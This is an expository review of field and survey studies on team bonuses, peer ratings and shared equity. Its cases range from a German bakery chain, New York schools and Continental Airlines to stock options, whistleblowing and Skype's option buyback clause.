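*Global virtual teams in education* (Román-Calderón, Robledo-Ardila and Velez-Calle, 2021) studied peer ratings in X-Culture, an international consulting competition that universities include in their business courses. Griffin's *Peer assessment in motivating student team-based activities* summarises the rules and results. Students worked online in teams of six for ten weeks, and the competition counted for at least 30 percent of their course grade. Each week they rated their teammates from 1 to 5 on work ethic, helpfulness, cooperation and leadership. Anyone who was rated below 2.0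 two weeks in a row had to leave the competition and got zero for that part of the course.

Only 1.6 percent of students had to leave. Students with lower scores tended to put in more effort in later weeks, and those whose scores fell more sharply increased their effort more abruptly. As in the Brown experiment, students who received a low score had time to improve before they could lose their place.

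Everyone in the competition faced the same rule, so the study cannot show how much of the improvement came from the threat of removal. Some students would have recovered from a bad week anyway. The study also reports little about the students who had to leave. Román-Calderón and colleagues warn that constant rating may damage trust and that its effect on effort may fade.

Tavoletti, Stephens and Dong (2019), in *The impact of peer evaluation on team effort, productivity, motivation and performance*, compared 895 international student teams across two successive rounds of a group project. Teams in the first round received no peer feedback during the project, while members of second-round teams rated one another and received feedback every week for eight weeks. The second-round teams reported more effort but lower motivation and productivity, and their results were not clearly better. Because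 the rounds took place at different times, other changes between them could have contributed to the differences.

Grieder and Schuhmacher's bonus pool and the votes at Brown produced much clearer gains than the weekly ratings did. In both experiments, members knew exactly what each colleague had contributed and could not increase their own pay by making a false report. The students in Rotterdam lacked that knowledge and rewarded whoever made the strongest impression. The students with the envelopes marked down their rivals because a prize was at stake. A start-up that divides equity by peer report may face both problems.

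## Field experiments in firms and schools

In the laboratory, groups with a fixed target usually missed it a few times and then stopped trying. A fixed target worked better at a German bakery chain. In *Team Incentives and Performance*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2017) offered the staff of about half of the chain's 193 shops a bonus for reaching their monthly sales target. Sales and the number of customers served both rose by about 3 percent.

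### The bakery bonus

The chain was under pressure from the discount supermarkets Aldi and Lidl, which had begun selling freshly baked bread in 2011. It paid its shop assistants a fixed wage of €9 to €11 an hour. When the researchers suggested a team bonus, some managers expected free-riding to make it useless. The firm could not use individual bonuses because it recorded only each shop's total sales and relied on staff to help one another.

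The working paper that preceded the article, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2015), describes the experiment in detail. The researchers ranked the shops by predicted sales, paired neighbours in the ranking and picked one of each pair at random. From April to June 2014, the teams in the chosen shops could earn these amounts:

| Monthly sales | Bonus for the whole team |
|---|---|
| Below target | Nothing |
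| On target, or less than 1% above it | €100 |
| 1–2% above | €150 |
| 2–3% above | €200 |
| 3–4% above | €250 |
| 4% or more above | €300 |

Members divided the bonus in proportion to the hours they had worked. An average shop had about seven assistants, of whom five qualified, so each of them could expect at most around €60 a month. The incentive to sell a little more was weak. Once a shop had reached its target, selling another €270, about 1% of an average shop's sales, added €50 to the bonus, or €10 each.

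The bakery staff lost nothing if they missed the target, because the bonus came on top of their normal wage. But under the target contract in Nalbantian and Schotter's experiment, students who worked hard and missed the target lost almost everything they had put in. The bakery targets were also achievable, since shops had met them in about 35 percent of months before the experiment.

The gain in sales was steady, at 2.9 percent in April, 3.7 percent in May and 2.9 percent in June. The chain then extended the bonus to all its shops, and the shops that had gone without it caught up. This makes it unlikely that the first group had been improving faster for some other reason. Staff knew the bonus only as a company pilot scheme, so they were not trying to please researchers. Surveys found no change in job satisfaction, and staff turnover did not rise.

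Friebel and colleagues calculate that each dollar spent on bonuses brought in $3.80 of extra sales and $2.10 of extra operating profit before subtracting the bonus itself. Over the three months, the extra sales added about €134,000 to operating profit. The bonuses cost about €63,000, including the larger bonuses that supervisors and managers earned from the same sales. Setting up the scheme cost another €25,000, which left the firm about €46,000 better off.

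### What the staff did differently

The average customer spent almost the same as before, so the extra sales came from serving more people. Research assistants who posed as customers in 140 shops heard "Would you like anything else?" only slightly more often in shops with the bonus, and the difference could have been due to chance.

The gain probably came from staff working faster and helping one another more. In interviews afterwards, assistants described making sandwiches or cleaning the coffee machine during a quiet shift so that the next shift could concentrate on customers. At busy times, a queue moves faster if one person works the till while another hands over the bread. Opening hours could not explain the gain, because most shops had to keep the hours of the supermarket that housed them.

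Shorter queues matter most where customers are in a hurry and have other bakeries nearby. The bonus worked better in areas with higher rents, and the American Economic Association's *Ensuring that everybody wins* (2017) reports that shops in smaller towns gained less than urban ones. The working paper put the rise at 5.5 percent in big towns and zero in villages, but the researchers later revised their figures by location.

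### Team size, ineligible colleagues and easy targets

The working paper also divides the shops into quarters by several characteristics and estimates the bonus's effect on sales in each.

| Shops ranked by | Lowest quarter | Second | Third | Highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of staff who could earn the bonus | 0.1% | 2.2% | 4.1% | 5.9% |
| Share of hours worked by staff who could not | 7.1% | 5.0% | 0.3% | −0.3% |
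| How often the shop had met its target before | 5.2% | 4.8% | 2.6% | −0.9% |

Each estimate has a margin of error of roughly three to six percentage points, so the patterns are more informative than the individual figures.

The estimates in the first row rise with shop size, the opposite of what free-riding alone would produce. The bonus was the same for every shop, so each person's share was smaller in a larger one. If efforts simply added up, as in the earlier worked example, total effort would be about the same in a team of any size, so the percentage gain would be smaller in a large shop. The location of larger shops in larger towns does not explain the pattern. Larger teams may gain more because they have more chances to help one another.

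The second row is the main evidence that efforts were complementary. About 30 percent of staff held "mini-jobs", which paid up to €450 a month free of tax. The firm left them out of the bonus because it could have pushed them over the limit and reduced their take-home pay. The gain disappeared once mini-jobbers' share of the hours passed the middle of the range, perhaps because a slow colleague at the till cancels out the efforts of everyone else behind the counter. If efforts simply added up, the gain should have shrunk gradually as that share rose.

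It also suggests that peer pressure has limits. Staff who could earn the bonus had a reason to hurry the mini-jobbers along and worked closely enough with them to see who was slow, but there is no sign that they succeeded. Kandel and Lazear's theory explains part of this, since someone who gets no share of the bonus takes no money from colleagues by earning less of it. However, the researchers did not assign mini-jobbers to shops at random, so shops with many of them may have responded less for other reasons.

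Shops that had already been meeting their target in more than half of months did not respond. They could expect some bonus for carrying on as before. Even shops with a poor record responded, so the target was not out of reach for most of them.

The steps in the bonus schedule gave teams a reason to stop just after reaching one. Sales were within half a percent above the target in 7.5 percent of cases with the bonus and 4.5 percent without it. But there was no corresponding shortage of cases just below the target, and teams with the bonus also more often sold well past the level at which the bonus stopped rising. Staff saw sales figures every week, but demand varied too much for them to control a month's total precisely, and one shop missed its target by €8.

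A permanent scheme could have a different problem, because the firm based each year's targets on past sales, so a good year would make the next year's bonus harder to earn. The 2014 targets were already fixed when the experiment began, and the study ended that December, before staff could learn whether their success would raise their next targets.

### New York's school bonuses

New York City offered more money to much larger teams. From 2007–08 to 2009–10, the city and its teachers' union ran a bonus programme in more than 200 schools with many disadvantaged students. Fryer conducted the random draw that selected the schools (*Teacher Incentives and Student Achievement*, 2011).

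A school that met its yearly target received $3,000 for each unionised member of staff, or about $180,000 for a typical school with sixty teachers. A school that got at least 75 percent of the way to its target received half as much. The target came from the city's school report cards, which combined test results, students' progress, attendance and surveys. Over the three years, schools earned about $75 million.

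At each school, a committee of the principal, someone the principal named and two union members had to agree unanimously on how to divide the school's bonus. The rules prohibited only a division based on seniority, so a committee could have given everything to the teachers whose students improved most, or allocated the money by lottery.

Most committees chose nearly equal shares. According to the Fordham Institute's summary of Fryer's paper, over 80 percent of schools divided the money equally. RAND, which carried out the official evaluation, also found in *What New York City's Experiment with Schoolwide Performance Bonuses Tells Us About Pay for Performance* that most committees gave nearly everyone about $3,000. The exceptions were usually people who had worked part-time or for only part of the year.

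Marsh (2012), in *Micropolitics of Implementing a School-Based Bonus Policy*, found that a significant proportion of committee members wanted some differences in pay. Marsh attributes the choice of equal shares to a belief in equality, outside political pressure, a wish to avoid conflict and the design of the programme. The unanimity rule probably contributed, since any one member could block a plan that paid some colleagues less. Committees also had to settle the division before anyone knew how hard each teacher would work that year.

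The programme did not raise achievement. Fryer measured its effects in standard deviations, which makes results from different tests comparable. In elementary schools, the effect was −0.015 a year in maths and −0.011 in reading, neither distinguishable from zero. In middle schools, scores fell by 0.048 in maths and 0.032 in reading, both statistically significant. Fryer also found no improvement in students' attendance or graduation, and no sign that teachers missed fewer days or stayed longer in their jobs.

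### Free-riding among teachers

An average school in the programme had about 55 teachers, but only 16 taught students whose test scores counted towards the target. The other 39 could do little to affect the test results that largely decided their bonus. Even a teacher of tested students had only a small influence. Suppose a certain amount of extra work would raise the chance of a $3,000 bonus by 16 percentage points if one teacher taught all the tested students. With 16 teachers, the same work might raise it by one point, an expected gain of $30.

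Goodman and Turner (2012), in *The Design of Teacher Incentive Pay and Educational Outcomes*, compared schools by the number of teachers with tested students. Elementary schools in the quarter with the fewest had at most ten such maths teachers, and middle schools had at most five. In these schools, the programme raised maths scores by 0.08 standard deviations in its first year. The second-year estimate was similar but not statistically significant, and reading scores did not improve significantly in either year.

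In the other three quarters of schools, the programme lowered maths scores. Free-riding could explain why the bonus had no benefit in larger schools, but not why it did harm. Goodman and Turner suggest that the offer of money may have weakened teachers' own motivation, and that the incentive was strong enough to make up for this only in small groups. The draw randomly assigned eligibility for the bonus but not school size, so small and large schools may also differ in other ways.

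The researchers also used a pre-programme survey in which teachers reported how much they supported one another and worked together. In schools with below-average cohesion, the programme appeared to lower maths scores in both years. In schools with above-average cohesion, the estimates were positive but too small to rule out chance. Colleagues who plan lessons together can help one another and notice who is coasting, and the survey could not separate these two advantages. *Team Incentives, Social Cohesion, and Performance* (Delfgaauw, Dur and colleagues, 2019) studied the link between cohesion and team pay in a separate field experiment.

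Fryer doubts that group pay was the main problem. He points to a trial in 300 Indian schools, where bonuses for whole schools and for individual teachers worked equally well in the first year. In Nashville, maths teachers could each earn up to $15,000 for their own students' progress, but their students did no better, which free-riding cannot explain. The Indian trial's second year gives more support to Goodman and Turner, because the gain from individual bonuses reached 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 for group bonuses.

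Fryer's preferred explanation is that American schemes were too complicated and gave teachers too little control over the result. RAND found that more than a third of New York teachers did not understand key parts of the programme. The bakery staff, by contrast, had a single sales target. The firm told them that, for a medium-sized shop, selling 1 percent more meant selling an extra ten rolls, two loaves, two sandwiches and four cups of coffee a day.

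Complexity may not fully explain the result either. The city also imposed sanctions on schools with poor report cards, and Goodman and Turner cite earlier research showing that these sanctions raised achievement, so teachers could respond to the same measures when the consequences were different. The sanctions might also have left little room for the bonus to raise achievement further, although Goodman and Turner found that the bonus worked no better in schools under less pressure.

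### When workers choose their teammates

Pickers on a British fruit farm formed their own teams, whereas the bakery chain's head office assigned staff to shops and New York's teachers already had their colleagues when the programme began. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2013), in *Team Incentives*, studied what happened when the farm published a ranking of the teams' productivity, and when it also offered a prize to the best team.

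The ranking alone lowered average productivity by 14 percent, while the prize tournament raised it by 24 percent. The ranking lowered productivity only among the least productive teams, and the prize raised it only among the most productive ones. A fixed prize does little to motivate teams that expect to lose.

Both changes led pickers to team up with people of similar ability instead of with their friends. Strong workers have more to gain from strong teammates when they care about the ranking or the prize, so weaker workers are left with one another. Friends can be productive teammates because they are less willing to let each other down, so splitting them up can reduce a team's effort. Bandiera and colleagues use this to explain how a team incentive can lower output.

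An experiment with fixed teams cannot measure this effect. When a firm lets people choose their projects, a new team bonus may mostly change who works with whom. The average can also hide growing inequality between teams, since the prize helped only the teams already at the top.

### Why the bakery and the schools differed

| | Bakery | New York schools |
|---|---|---|
| People sharing the bonus | About 5 | About 55 teachers, 16 of them with tested students |
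| Largest bonus each | About €60 a month | About $3,000 a year |
| Bonus relative to pay | 3.9% of quarterly earnings, on average, for those who received one | 3–7% of yearly pay |
| Target | One month's sales | A yearly score combining several measures |
| View of colleagues' work | Staff share a counter | Teachers mostly work in separate classrooms |
| Average effect | Sales up about 3% | No gain in test scores |

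Team size may explain the difference between the bakeries and the schools better than bonus size does, since the school bonus was at least as large relative to pay. However, larger bakery teams seemed to respond more, while schools responded better when fewer teachers taught tested students. These findings are compatible if the response depends on how much one person's work affects the result and whether colleagues can help. An extra assistant in a busy shop can shorten the queue for everyone, while an extra maths teacher mainly reduces the other teachers' influence on the school's score.

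Distance from the target clearly mattered in the bakery, where the bonus was wasted on shops that usually met their targets anyway. New York's threshold could have caused the same problem, and could also have failed to motivate schools with no realistic chance of reaching it. The Indian scheme avoided both problems by paying for each improvement in scores.

Selling bread and picking fruit are also more routine than building a company. A 2018 field experiment by Englmaier, Grimm, Schindler and Schudy tested bonuses for teams doing non-routine analytical work, which is closer to what founders and engineers do.

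Equity differs even more in its timing. Members of a bakery team that missed its April target lost at most €60 each and could try again in May, and after three months they had seen three results. A founder may wait years for a single payoff and may have accepted a lower salary in return for the equity. The sum at stake can be thousands of times larger, which strengthens the incentive, but founders don't get a series of small payments that would help them learn whether their colleagues will do their part.

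## Studies of firms and partnerships that share ownership

About five people shared each bakery bonus, but some companies tie pay to a result that tens of thousands of people produce together. Theory predicts that such pay will barely change how hard anyone works, because each person receives so little of what they add. If 35,000 employees split a company's profit equally, one who brings in an extra $1,000 receives less than three cents of it.

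Researchers can rarely assign joint pay at random in companies this large, so most compare firms or workers that have it with others that don't. These comparisons can suffer from selection bias, because firms that choose joint pay may differ from the rest in ways that would have affected their performance anyway. For example, firms tend to start share plans when their profits and share prices are already rising.

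### The Continental Airlines bonus

In February 1995, Continental Airlines began offering its 35,000 hourly employees a bonus of $65 each for every month the company ranked in the top five of ten airlines for punctuality. Aviation Week's *Continental* put the cost of the first payment at $2.3 million. Almost no employee could have raised the chance of a bonus by a full percentage point through extra work, and one who did would have gained 65 cents a month on average.

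Knez and Simester (2001), in *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines*, nevertheless found that the scheme raised performance. In a 2000 version of the paper, they compared changes in performance at airports where workers could earn the bonus with changes at airports where outside firms supplied the staff, who were not eligible for it.

That comparison matters because Continental changed several things at once. In 1994 it ranked last of the ten airlines for punctuality. Under its recovery plan, it also gave planes more time between flights and replaced or moved the senior manager at every airport, according to *Quality Disclosure and Gaming* (Forbes, Lederman and Tombe, 2011). A looser schedule should help punctuality everywhere, so comparing the two groups of airports removes much of its effect. But Continental did not choose at random which airports to staff itself,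 and a new manager may achieve more with the company's own employees than with a contractor's.

Knez and Simester attribute the result to mutual monitoring. Continental's employees worked in autonomous groups, whose members could see who was holding up a flight and press that person to hurry. A plane cannot leave until the bags are on board and the passengers are seated, so one slow worker can waste everyone else's effort at the gate.

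But employees can leave it to others to put pressure on slow colleagues, just as they can leave the work to others, and in a company this large money alone would not have overcome that. The bonus may have worked partly by showing that punctuality now mattered, or by making a slow colleague's behaviour seem unfair to the rest.

Some employees who received the bonus, such as reservations agents, had no influence on punctuality. A reservations agent who slacks off does not make a plane late, so the bonus gave these agents no reason to work harder. In a chapter of *From Worst to First* titled "Which Part of This Watch Don't You Think We Need?", Gordon Bethune, then Continental's chief executive, recalls that an employee at a meeting in Newark asked why reservations agents got the bonus too.

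### How employees gamed the punctuality target

The way employees gamed the bonus is some of the best evidence that it changed their behaviour. The US Department of Transportation counts a flight as late if it arrives at least 15 minutes behind schedule. Forbes and colleagues predicted each flight's delay at touchdown, then looked at how long the plane took to reach the gate. During the first three years of Continental's bonus, flights predicted to arrive 15 to 16 minutes late spent about 13 percent less time taxiing in than flights predicted to arrive less than 10 minutes late. They also taxied in faster than flights that were running much later.

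Nothing else in the recovery plan should have affected flights near the cutoff differently from other flights. Managers also could not have arranged it far in advance, because nobody knows until shortly before landing which flights will be 14 minutes late and which will be 16.

Forbes and colleagues found signs that the improvement came partly from quicker taxiing and partly from false reports, which were possible on planes whose arrival times employees recorded by hand. Continental stopped counting Southwest, America West and Alaska Airlines in its bonus ranking because it objected to their manual reporting, according to Aviation Week's *Continental Questions Manual Reporting Of Ontime Data*.

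Aviation Week's *Continental has paid* reports that Continental ranked second to Southwest one September, missing first place by one minute on eight flights a day and two minutes on another two.

Four other airlines later introduced similar bonuses:

| Airline | Bonus began | Rank needed at first | Airlines ranked | Months paid in first year | Signs of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental | 1995 | Top 5 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
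| TWA | 1996 | Top 5 | 10 | 4 | Yes |
| American | 2003 | Top 2 | 17 | 0 | No |
| US Airways | 2005 | First | 20 | 0 | No |
| United | 2009 | Top 2 | 17–20 | 1 | No |

Each bonus covered a whole airline, so employees at all five were similarly tempted to free-ride. They gamed the target only where they had a realistic chance of reaching it. The later three airlines had to compete with Hawaiian and Aloha, one of which took first place in 98 percent of months from November 2003 to the end of 2010. However, five airlines are a small sample, and employees of the later three may have had fewer arrival times to record by hand.

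Continental kept its scheme going for years. Breaking Travel News' *Continental airlines ranked No. 1 for on-time performance in 2000* reports that the airline paid bonuses in 11 months of 2000 and had paid $157 million since the scheme began.

### Garment workers who joined teams

Hamilton, Nickerson and Owan (2003), in *Team Incentives and Worker Heterogeneity*, found that adopting teams raised productivity by 14 percent on average at an American garment plant. Over three years, the plant moved workers from individual piece rates to an equal share of their team's piece rate, a change that theory predicts will reduce output.

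The most productive workers tended to join teams first, even though many of them earned less as a result. If people cared only about money, one would expect the opposite, since the best workers lose most by sharing. Because the best workers joined first, simply comparing team members with everyone else would have exaggerated the benefit of teams. Hamilton and colleagues could avoid this because the plant had records of what workers produced before they joined.

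A plant that put everyone into teams at once might gain less than 14 percent. The gain was largest in the earliest teams and shrank as more people joined. Hamilton and colleagues take this as a sign that teams draw on collaborative skills that are of little use to someone sewing alone. Workers with those skills presumably volunteered early. The work also changed along with the pay, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from the group piece rate.

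Teams with a wider mix of abilities produced more than uniform teams with the same average ability, perhaps because weaker members learned from stronger ones. The fruit pickers described earlier, by contrast, chose teammates of similar ability once the farm ranked their teams.

### Options and shares for ordinary employees

In *Why Do Some Firms Give Stock Options to All Employees?*, Oyer and Schaefer (2004) cite a government survey in which only 2.7 percent of American workplaces granted options to anyone but their owners in 1999. Employees who earned less than $35,000 made up two thirds of the surveyed workforce but received 1.6 percent of the options' value. Non-executives who earned more than $75,000 received 61 percent. Studies of "broad-based" options are therefore largely about well-paid professionals and middle managers.

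Hochberg and Lindsey (2010), in *Incentives, Targeting, and Firm Performance*, found that companies performed better after non-executives' options gave them a larger stake in the share price. The gain was concentrated in companies with fewer employees and better growth prospects, and in those that granted options broadly. The National Center for Employee Ownership (NCEO), which provides its members with information about such plans, summarised the study in *New Study Shows Broad-Based Stock Option Plans Improve Performance*. Companies that granted options broadly later earned a higher return on assets than others in their industry, while those that granted them narrowly earned a lower one.

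A company that expects to do well may grant more options, in which case good performance would follow the options without being caused by them. Hochberg and Lindsey addressed this with an "instrumental variables" method, which, according to an earlier version of the paper, draws on the characteristics of the labour markets in which companies compete. It uses only the differences in option grants that come from a company's labour market, not from its own prospects. This works if the labour market affects performance only through the options. A boom that leads every local employer to offer options could also raise their profits directly, and the method would then overstate the effect of the options.

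*Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (Kim and Ouimet, 2014) studied firms that set up employee stock ownership plans (ESOPs), which hold shares on behalf of employees. In firms of moderate size, plans with less than 5 percent of the shares benefited both employees and shareholders. The effects were weaker in firms with many employees, as one would expect if employees free-ride.

Larger stakes did not bring larger gains. Some plans that held more than 5 percent of a firm's shares raised productivity and pay, but their average effect was small. Kim and Ouimet attribute this to why firms created the plans. Some wanted to save cash by replacing wages with shares, and others wanted friendly shareholders who would help them resist a takeover. Firms with large stakes in their sample therefore often had other problems, so the result does not show that employees work less when they own more.

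Aboody, Johnson and Kasznik studied companies that repriced their stock options, which means lowering the strike price after the shares have fallen so that holders can again gain if the company improves. According to Innovations Report's *Stock Options Improve Executive Performance but Have Minimal Effect on Rank-and-File Workers*, they found that options improved company performance when executives held them, but found no evidence of this for other employees. This evidence comes from firms in trouble, where staff may doubt that their effort can raise the share price.

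Across many studies, employee ownership is associated with slightly better firm performance on average. *Sharing Ownership via Employee Stock Ownership* reviewed more than 50 large studies and found better outcomes on average, with many exceptions. NCEO cites a later analysis that combined 102 studies of almost 57,000 firms and found a correlation of 0.04, which means that differences in employee ownership account for less than 0.2 percent of the variation in performance between firms.

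Most of this research covers publicly traded companies, where employees own only 2 to 3 percent of the shares on average. Optio Incentives, which sells services for share plans, notes that more than 99 percent of American ESOPs are in closely held companies, where employees usually own far more. Researchers have now studied these companies by linking census records on factories to pension filings. NCEO reports that output per hour rose 12.9 percent between 2010 and 2015, or about 2.6 percent a year, at factories whose firms adopted an ESOP in that period and already gave most staff some group performance pay. The researchers controlled for differences in management practices, equipment, union membership and industry, but could not control for whatever led an owner to sell shares to the staff.

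### Recruitment and retention instead of effort

Oyer and Schaefer doubt that firms grant options to ordinary employees to make them work harder. They used an NCEO survey of companies that offered options to most of their staff. At the median firm, which had 180 employees, a middle manager got options worth $92,000, about a year's salary. The options gave the manager 0.04 percent of any rise in the firm's value, or about 40 cents for every $1,000.

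They then asked what would justify these grants as incentives. Employees dislike risk, so a dollar's worth of options is worth less than a dollar to them, and the firm has to make up the difference. If the firm chose the number of options to motivate people, the last few it granted must have produced enough extra effort to cover that cost. The actual grants then imply how much extra value each manager must have created. The table shows two of the firms, with managers who mind risk less than most people.

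| | Small firm | Large firm |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | Under 50 | Over 10,000 |
| Manager's salary | $38,000 | $90,000 |
| Value of the manager's options | $52,000 | $272,000 |
| Manager's gain from adding $1,000 to the firm's value | 15 cents | About 0.1 cents |
| Extra value the manager must create each year | $10,200 | $63,500 |
| What that effort costs the manager each year | $2.60 | 2.3 cents |
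| What the risk costs the manager each year | $4,600 | $22,600 |

The large firm's options would make sense as incentives only if they led each manager to create $63,500 of value a year through effort that cost the manager two cents. If managers have a more typical dislike of risk, the figures rise to $1.5 million and 50 cents. Oyer and Schaefer find this implausible, because a firm could surely find a cheaper way to identify and reward such valuable and easy work.

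In their model, watching colleagues is a form of effort, so the model also gives reason to doubt that people will monitor each other for financial gain. It leaves out guilt and shame, which could make people work harder than their own stake justifies.

Oyer and Schaefer prefer two other explanations, one of which is that options may attract people who are optimistic about the share price. At 205 of the 216 firms, a fairly risk-tolerant manager who expected the share price to rise by 25 percent a year would have preferred the actual package to an all-cash package costing the firm the same amount. That is an ambitious forecast, but these firms' shares had risen faster in 1999. Nobody asked the managers what they expected, so the calculation shows only that optimism could explain the grants.

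Options may also help retain employees. Deferred cash that employees forfeit by leaving can do this too, but its value doesn't change with the job market. Suppose a firm promises an engineer $100,000 for staying four years. In a boom, rivals may offer enough to lure the engineer away, and in a slump, the firm owes the full amount even though nobody else is hiring. Options worth $100,000 when granted tend to rise and fall in value with the industry, and so with what rivals would pay. If market salaries for middle managers move by $5,000 to $20,000 within a few years, options can be cheaper than constantly adjusting pay.

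Data from 798 listed companies fit this account fairly well. Those with broad option plans had more volatile share prices, and only 62 percent had positive cash flow, compared with 93 percent of the others. If options were mainly incentives, firms with volatile shares should use them less, because their employees would bear more risk. But Oyer and Schaefer acknowledge that effort may also be worth more in such firms. Companies with broad plans were also much smaller, averaging 970 employees compared with about 10,000, and options should motivate people most in small companies.

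These findings are compatible with those of Hochberg and Lindsey. A company that grants options to keep its engineers may perform better because experienced engineers stay, even if none of them works any harder. Higher profits after a grant could therefore come from either retention or effort. The difference matters for a start-up because equity that keeps a founder in the company does nothing to stop them from coasting.

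### Whether employees act against shirkers

In *Worker Responses to Shirking under Shared Capitalism* (2008), Freeman, Kruse and Blasi looked for mutual monitoring among employees. "Shared capitalism" is their term for profit sharing, group bonuses, employee shares and options. They asked more than 40,000 employees of 14 companies what they would do about a colleague who was not working as hard or as well as he or she should. Employees said how likely they were to speak to the colleague, a supervisor or their work group.

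Most employees thought they could tell when a colleague was shirking. Those with a stake in the group's results were more likely to say they would step in, especially where supervisors did not watch them closely and the company treated its staff well.

People may respond to a real shirker differently from how they say they would respond to an imaginary one. Selection is also a problem, because employees who buy shares in their company may already care more about it, and the 14 companies had all chosen some kind of shared pay. The survey supports the account of Continental's work groups, but it cannot show that bonuses or shares make indifferent employees vigilant about shirking.

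### Income sharing among doctors

Medical partnerships allow a more direct test of free-riding because a practice can count each doctor's patients even when the partners pool their fees. Some partners keep most of what they bill, while others divide the total equally. Gaynor and Gertler compared such practices in *Moral Hazard and Risk Spreading in Partnerships* (1995) and found that doctors saw fewer patients when they shared more of their income. Groups with more cautious doctors shared more, accepting some loss of effort in return for a steadier income.

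Doctors who want shorter days may seek out practices that share income equally, so those practices could record fewer visits even if sharing had no effect on how anyone worked. Gaynor and Gertler tried to separate this selection from the effect of sharing by modelling both how groups chose their pay rules and how doctors responded to them. This works only as far as the model captures why groups chose their rules. Doctors with fewer visits may also have spent longer on each one, so effort may have fallen by less than the number of visits did.

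The doctors behaved much more as the theory predicts than the garment workers did, perhaps because the work differs. A doctor who sees an extra patient does little to help a partner see more, while sewing teams could gain from cooperation that individual piece rates had discouraged.

### How founders split their equity

Founding teams are small enough for each member's share to matter, and many divide the equity equally. In *The First Deal* (2017), Hellmann and Wasserman studied several hundred start-ups and found that teams with equal splits were less likely to raise money from outside investors, particularly venture capitalists. Teams that spent longer negotiating were more likely to split the equity unequally.

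Hellmann and Wasserman's further tests pointed to selection, meaning that weaker teams tend to choose equal shares, rather than to equal shares damaging a company by, for example, giving the founder who contributes most too little reason to work. Founders who settle quickly on equal shares may be avoiding a difficult conversation about who will contribute what, and a team that avoids such conversations may also struggle to win over investors or run a business. If so, a team that switched to unequal shares just before meeting investors would gain little.

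The result also does not show which split produces the most effort. In the theory described earlier, equal shares are best when no founder's work can replace another's. In a comparison of equal and unequal splits, the equal group includes both teams that chose equality for that reason and teams that just wanted to avoid an argument.

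## Cases in which conditional equity was gamed or lost its value

Team equity can fail even when everyone works hard. Managers may fake the success that makes the equity valuable, or owners may take it back from employees before it pays off. A sale may also pay investors and founders while leaving other staff with little. Skype, Zynga, Good Technology and Windsurf made the news because employees felt cheated, so these cases show what can happen to conditional equity but not how often it does.

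### Options and silence about false accounts

Options gain value when the share price rises, even if false accounts caused the rise. Suppose an employee holds 1,000 options with a strike price of $10. The shares trade at $30 because of false accounts and would fall to $8 if the truth came out. The options are worth $20,000 before the fall and nothing after it. An employee who reports the lie gives up the $20,000 and may also lose the job, while one who keeps quiet may be able to sell before the price falls.

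Colleagues have the same reason to stay silent. If 500 people hold these options, reporting the fraud costs them $10 million in total, so the peer pressure that can curb shirking may also help hide fraud by discouraging anyone who is thinking of speaking up.

A stake too small to make people work harder can still be large enough to keep them from reporting fraud. The typical middle manager in Oyer and Schaefer's survey had almost nothing to gain from extra effort but held options worth $92,000, which a single report of fraud could have made worthless.

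Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016), in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, looked for this pattern in 663 firms whose shareholders had sued them for misreporting between 1996 and 2011. Posner (2016) gives the average size of the firms' option grants to ordinary employees:

| Firms | Options granted, as a share of all stock |
|---|---|
| Accused firms, before the alleged misreporting | 2.17% |
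| Accused firms, during it | 2.49% |
| Accused firms, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Comparison firms | 1.62% |

Firms accused of misreporting had granted options over 1.37 percent of their stock during the misreporting if an employee blew the whistle, compared with 2.44 percent if nobody did. Call and colleagues argue that firms use options to discourage whistleblowing, but acknowledge that their evidence is circumstantial because they could not observe why employees spoke up or stayed silent. *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, a published reply, also calls the evidence largely circumstantial, and puzzling in several respects.

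Growth is another possible explanation, since a fast-growing firm may grant more options to attract staff and also be more tempted to exaggerate its results. Size could matter too, since small firms often grant a larger fraction of their stock and have fewer employees who could report fraud. The sample also leaves out any fraud that was never discovered because employees stayed silent.

Employees can also inflate results themselves. Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western found that when ordinary employees' option pay rose, firms did more to flatter short-term results, for example by giving customers overly lenient credit or producing more goods than they needed (*How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). The link was stronger in firms with fewer employees, where each person has more influence on the share price, and weaker in firms with more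 independent boards. The researchers caution that options also encourage extra effort, which may outweigh this harm.

Paying managers for their silence can reduce their effort. *Earnings Manipulation and Incentives in Firms* (Friebel and Guriev, 2004) models a chief executive who exaggerates the firm's profit and pays a division manager to keep quiet about it. The manager is most likely to have proof when their own division has done badly. If success normally earns the manager 100 and failure earns nothing, a payment of 40 for silence after a failure cuts the gain from succeeding from 100 to 60. The chief executive can avoid this bargaining by giving managers short-term incentives, such as stock options, in advance.

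A contract could counter the incentive to stay silent by guaranteeing anyone who proves fraud the value their options had before the report. In the example, that would cost the company $20,000 per successful whistleblower. The guarantee would also reward people who waited for the false price to rise before speaking up, and it would have to require strong proof to discourage invented accusations. Since August 2011, an SEC programme has offered larger sums. Posner notes that it pays eligible whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties the SEC collects. The programme began too late to affect most of the cases Call and colleagues studied.

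### Skype's right to buy back vested options

Some former Skype employees did not share in the gains when the company was sold. Investors led by the private equity firm Silver Lake had bought the internet calling company from eBay, and in 2011 they agreed to sell it to Microsoft for $8.5 billion. Yee Lee, a product manager, had joined in March 2010 and resigned about a year later. In *How employees get screwed in private equity deals* (2011), Lee wrote that a clause in his option agreement made even vested shares worthless, and that one of Skype's lawyers had stated in a letter that his options had "no financial value".

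Skype's *Stock Option Grant Agreement* (2010) gave Lee options on 750 shares at $255.52 each, and 150 of them had vested when he left. Under the agreement, if the company chose to repurchase a departing employee's shares, the employee had to exercise the vested options and then accept the repurchase terms in a separate partnership agreement. According to Fortune (2011), those terms gave staff who quit within five years the lower of what they had paid for the shares and what the shares were worth.

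Lee had earned the right to buy his 150 shares, but he would therefore have paid $38,328 for them and received at most $38,328 back. Even if each share had been worth $500 more than he paid for it, he would have gained nothing instead of $75,000. The contract rewarded people for staying until the investors sold, whatever they had contributed before then.

Skype's spokesman told Reuters that the company used the clause to retain good people and that "you've got to be in it to win it" (*Skype options turn out to be worthless*, 2011). Silver Lake declined to comment. A defender of the clause argued in Fortune that whoever replaces a departing employee also needs options, and that cancelling the departed employee's shares makes room for the new grant without diluting everyone else.

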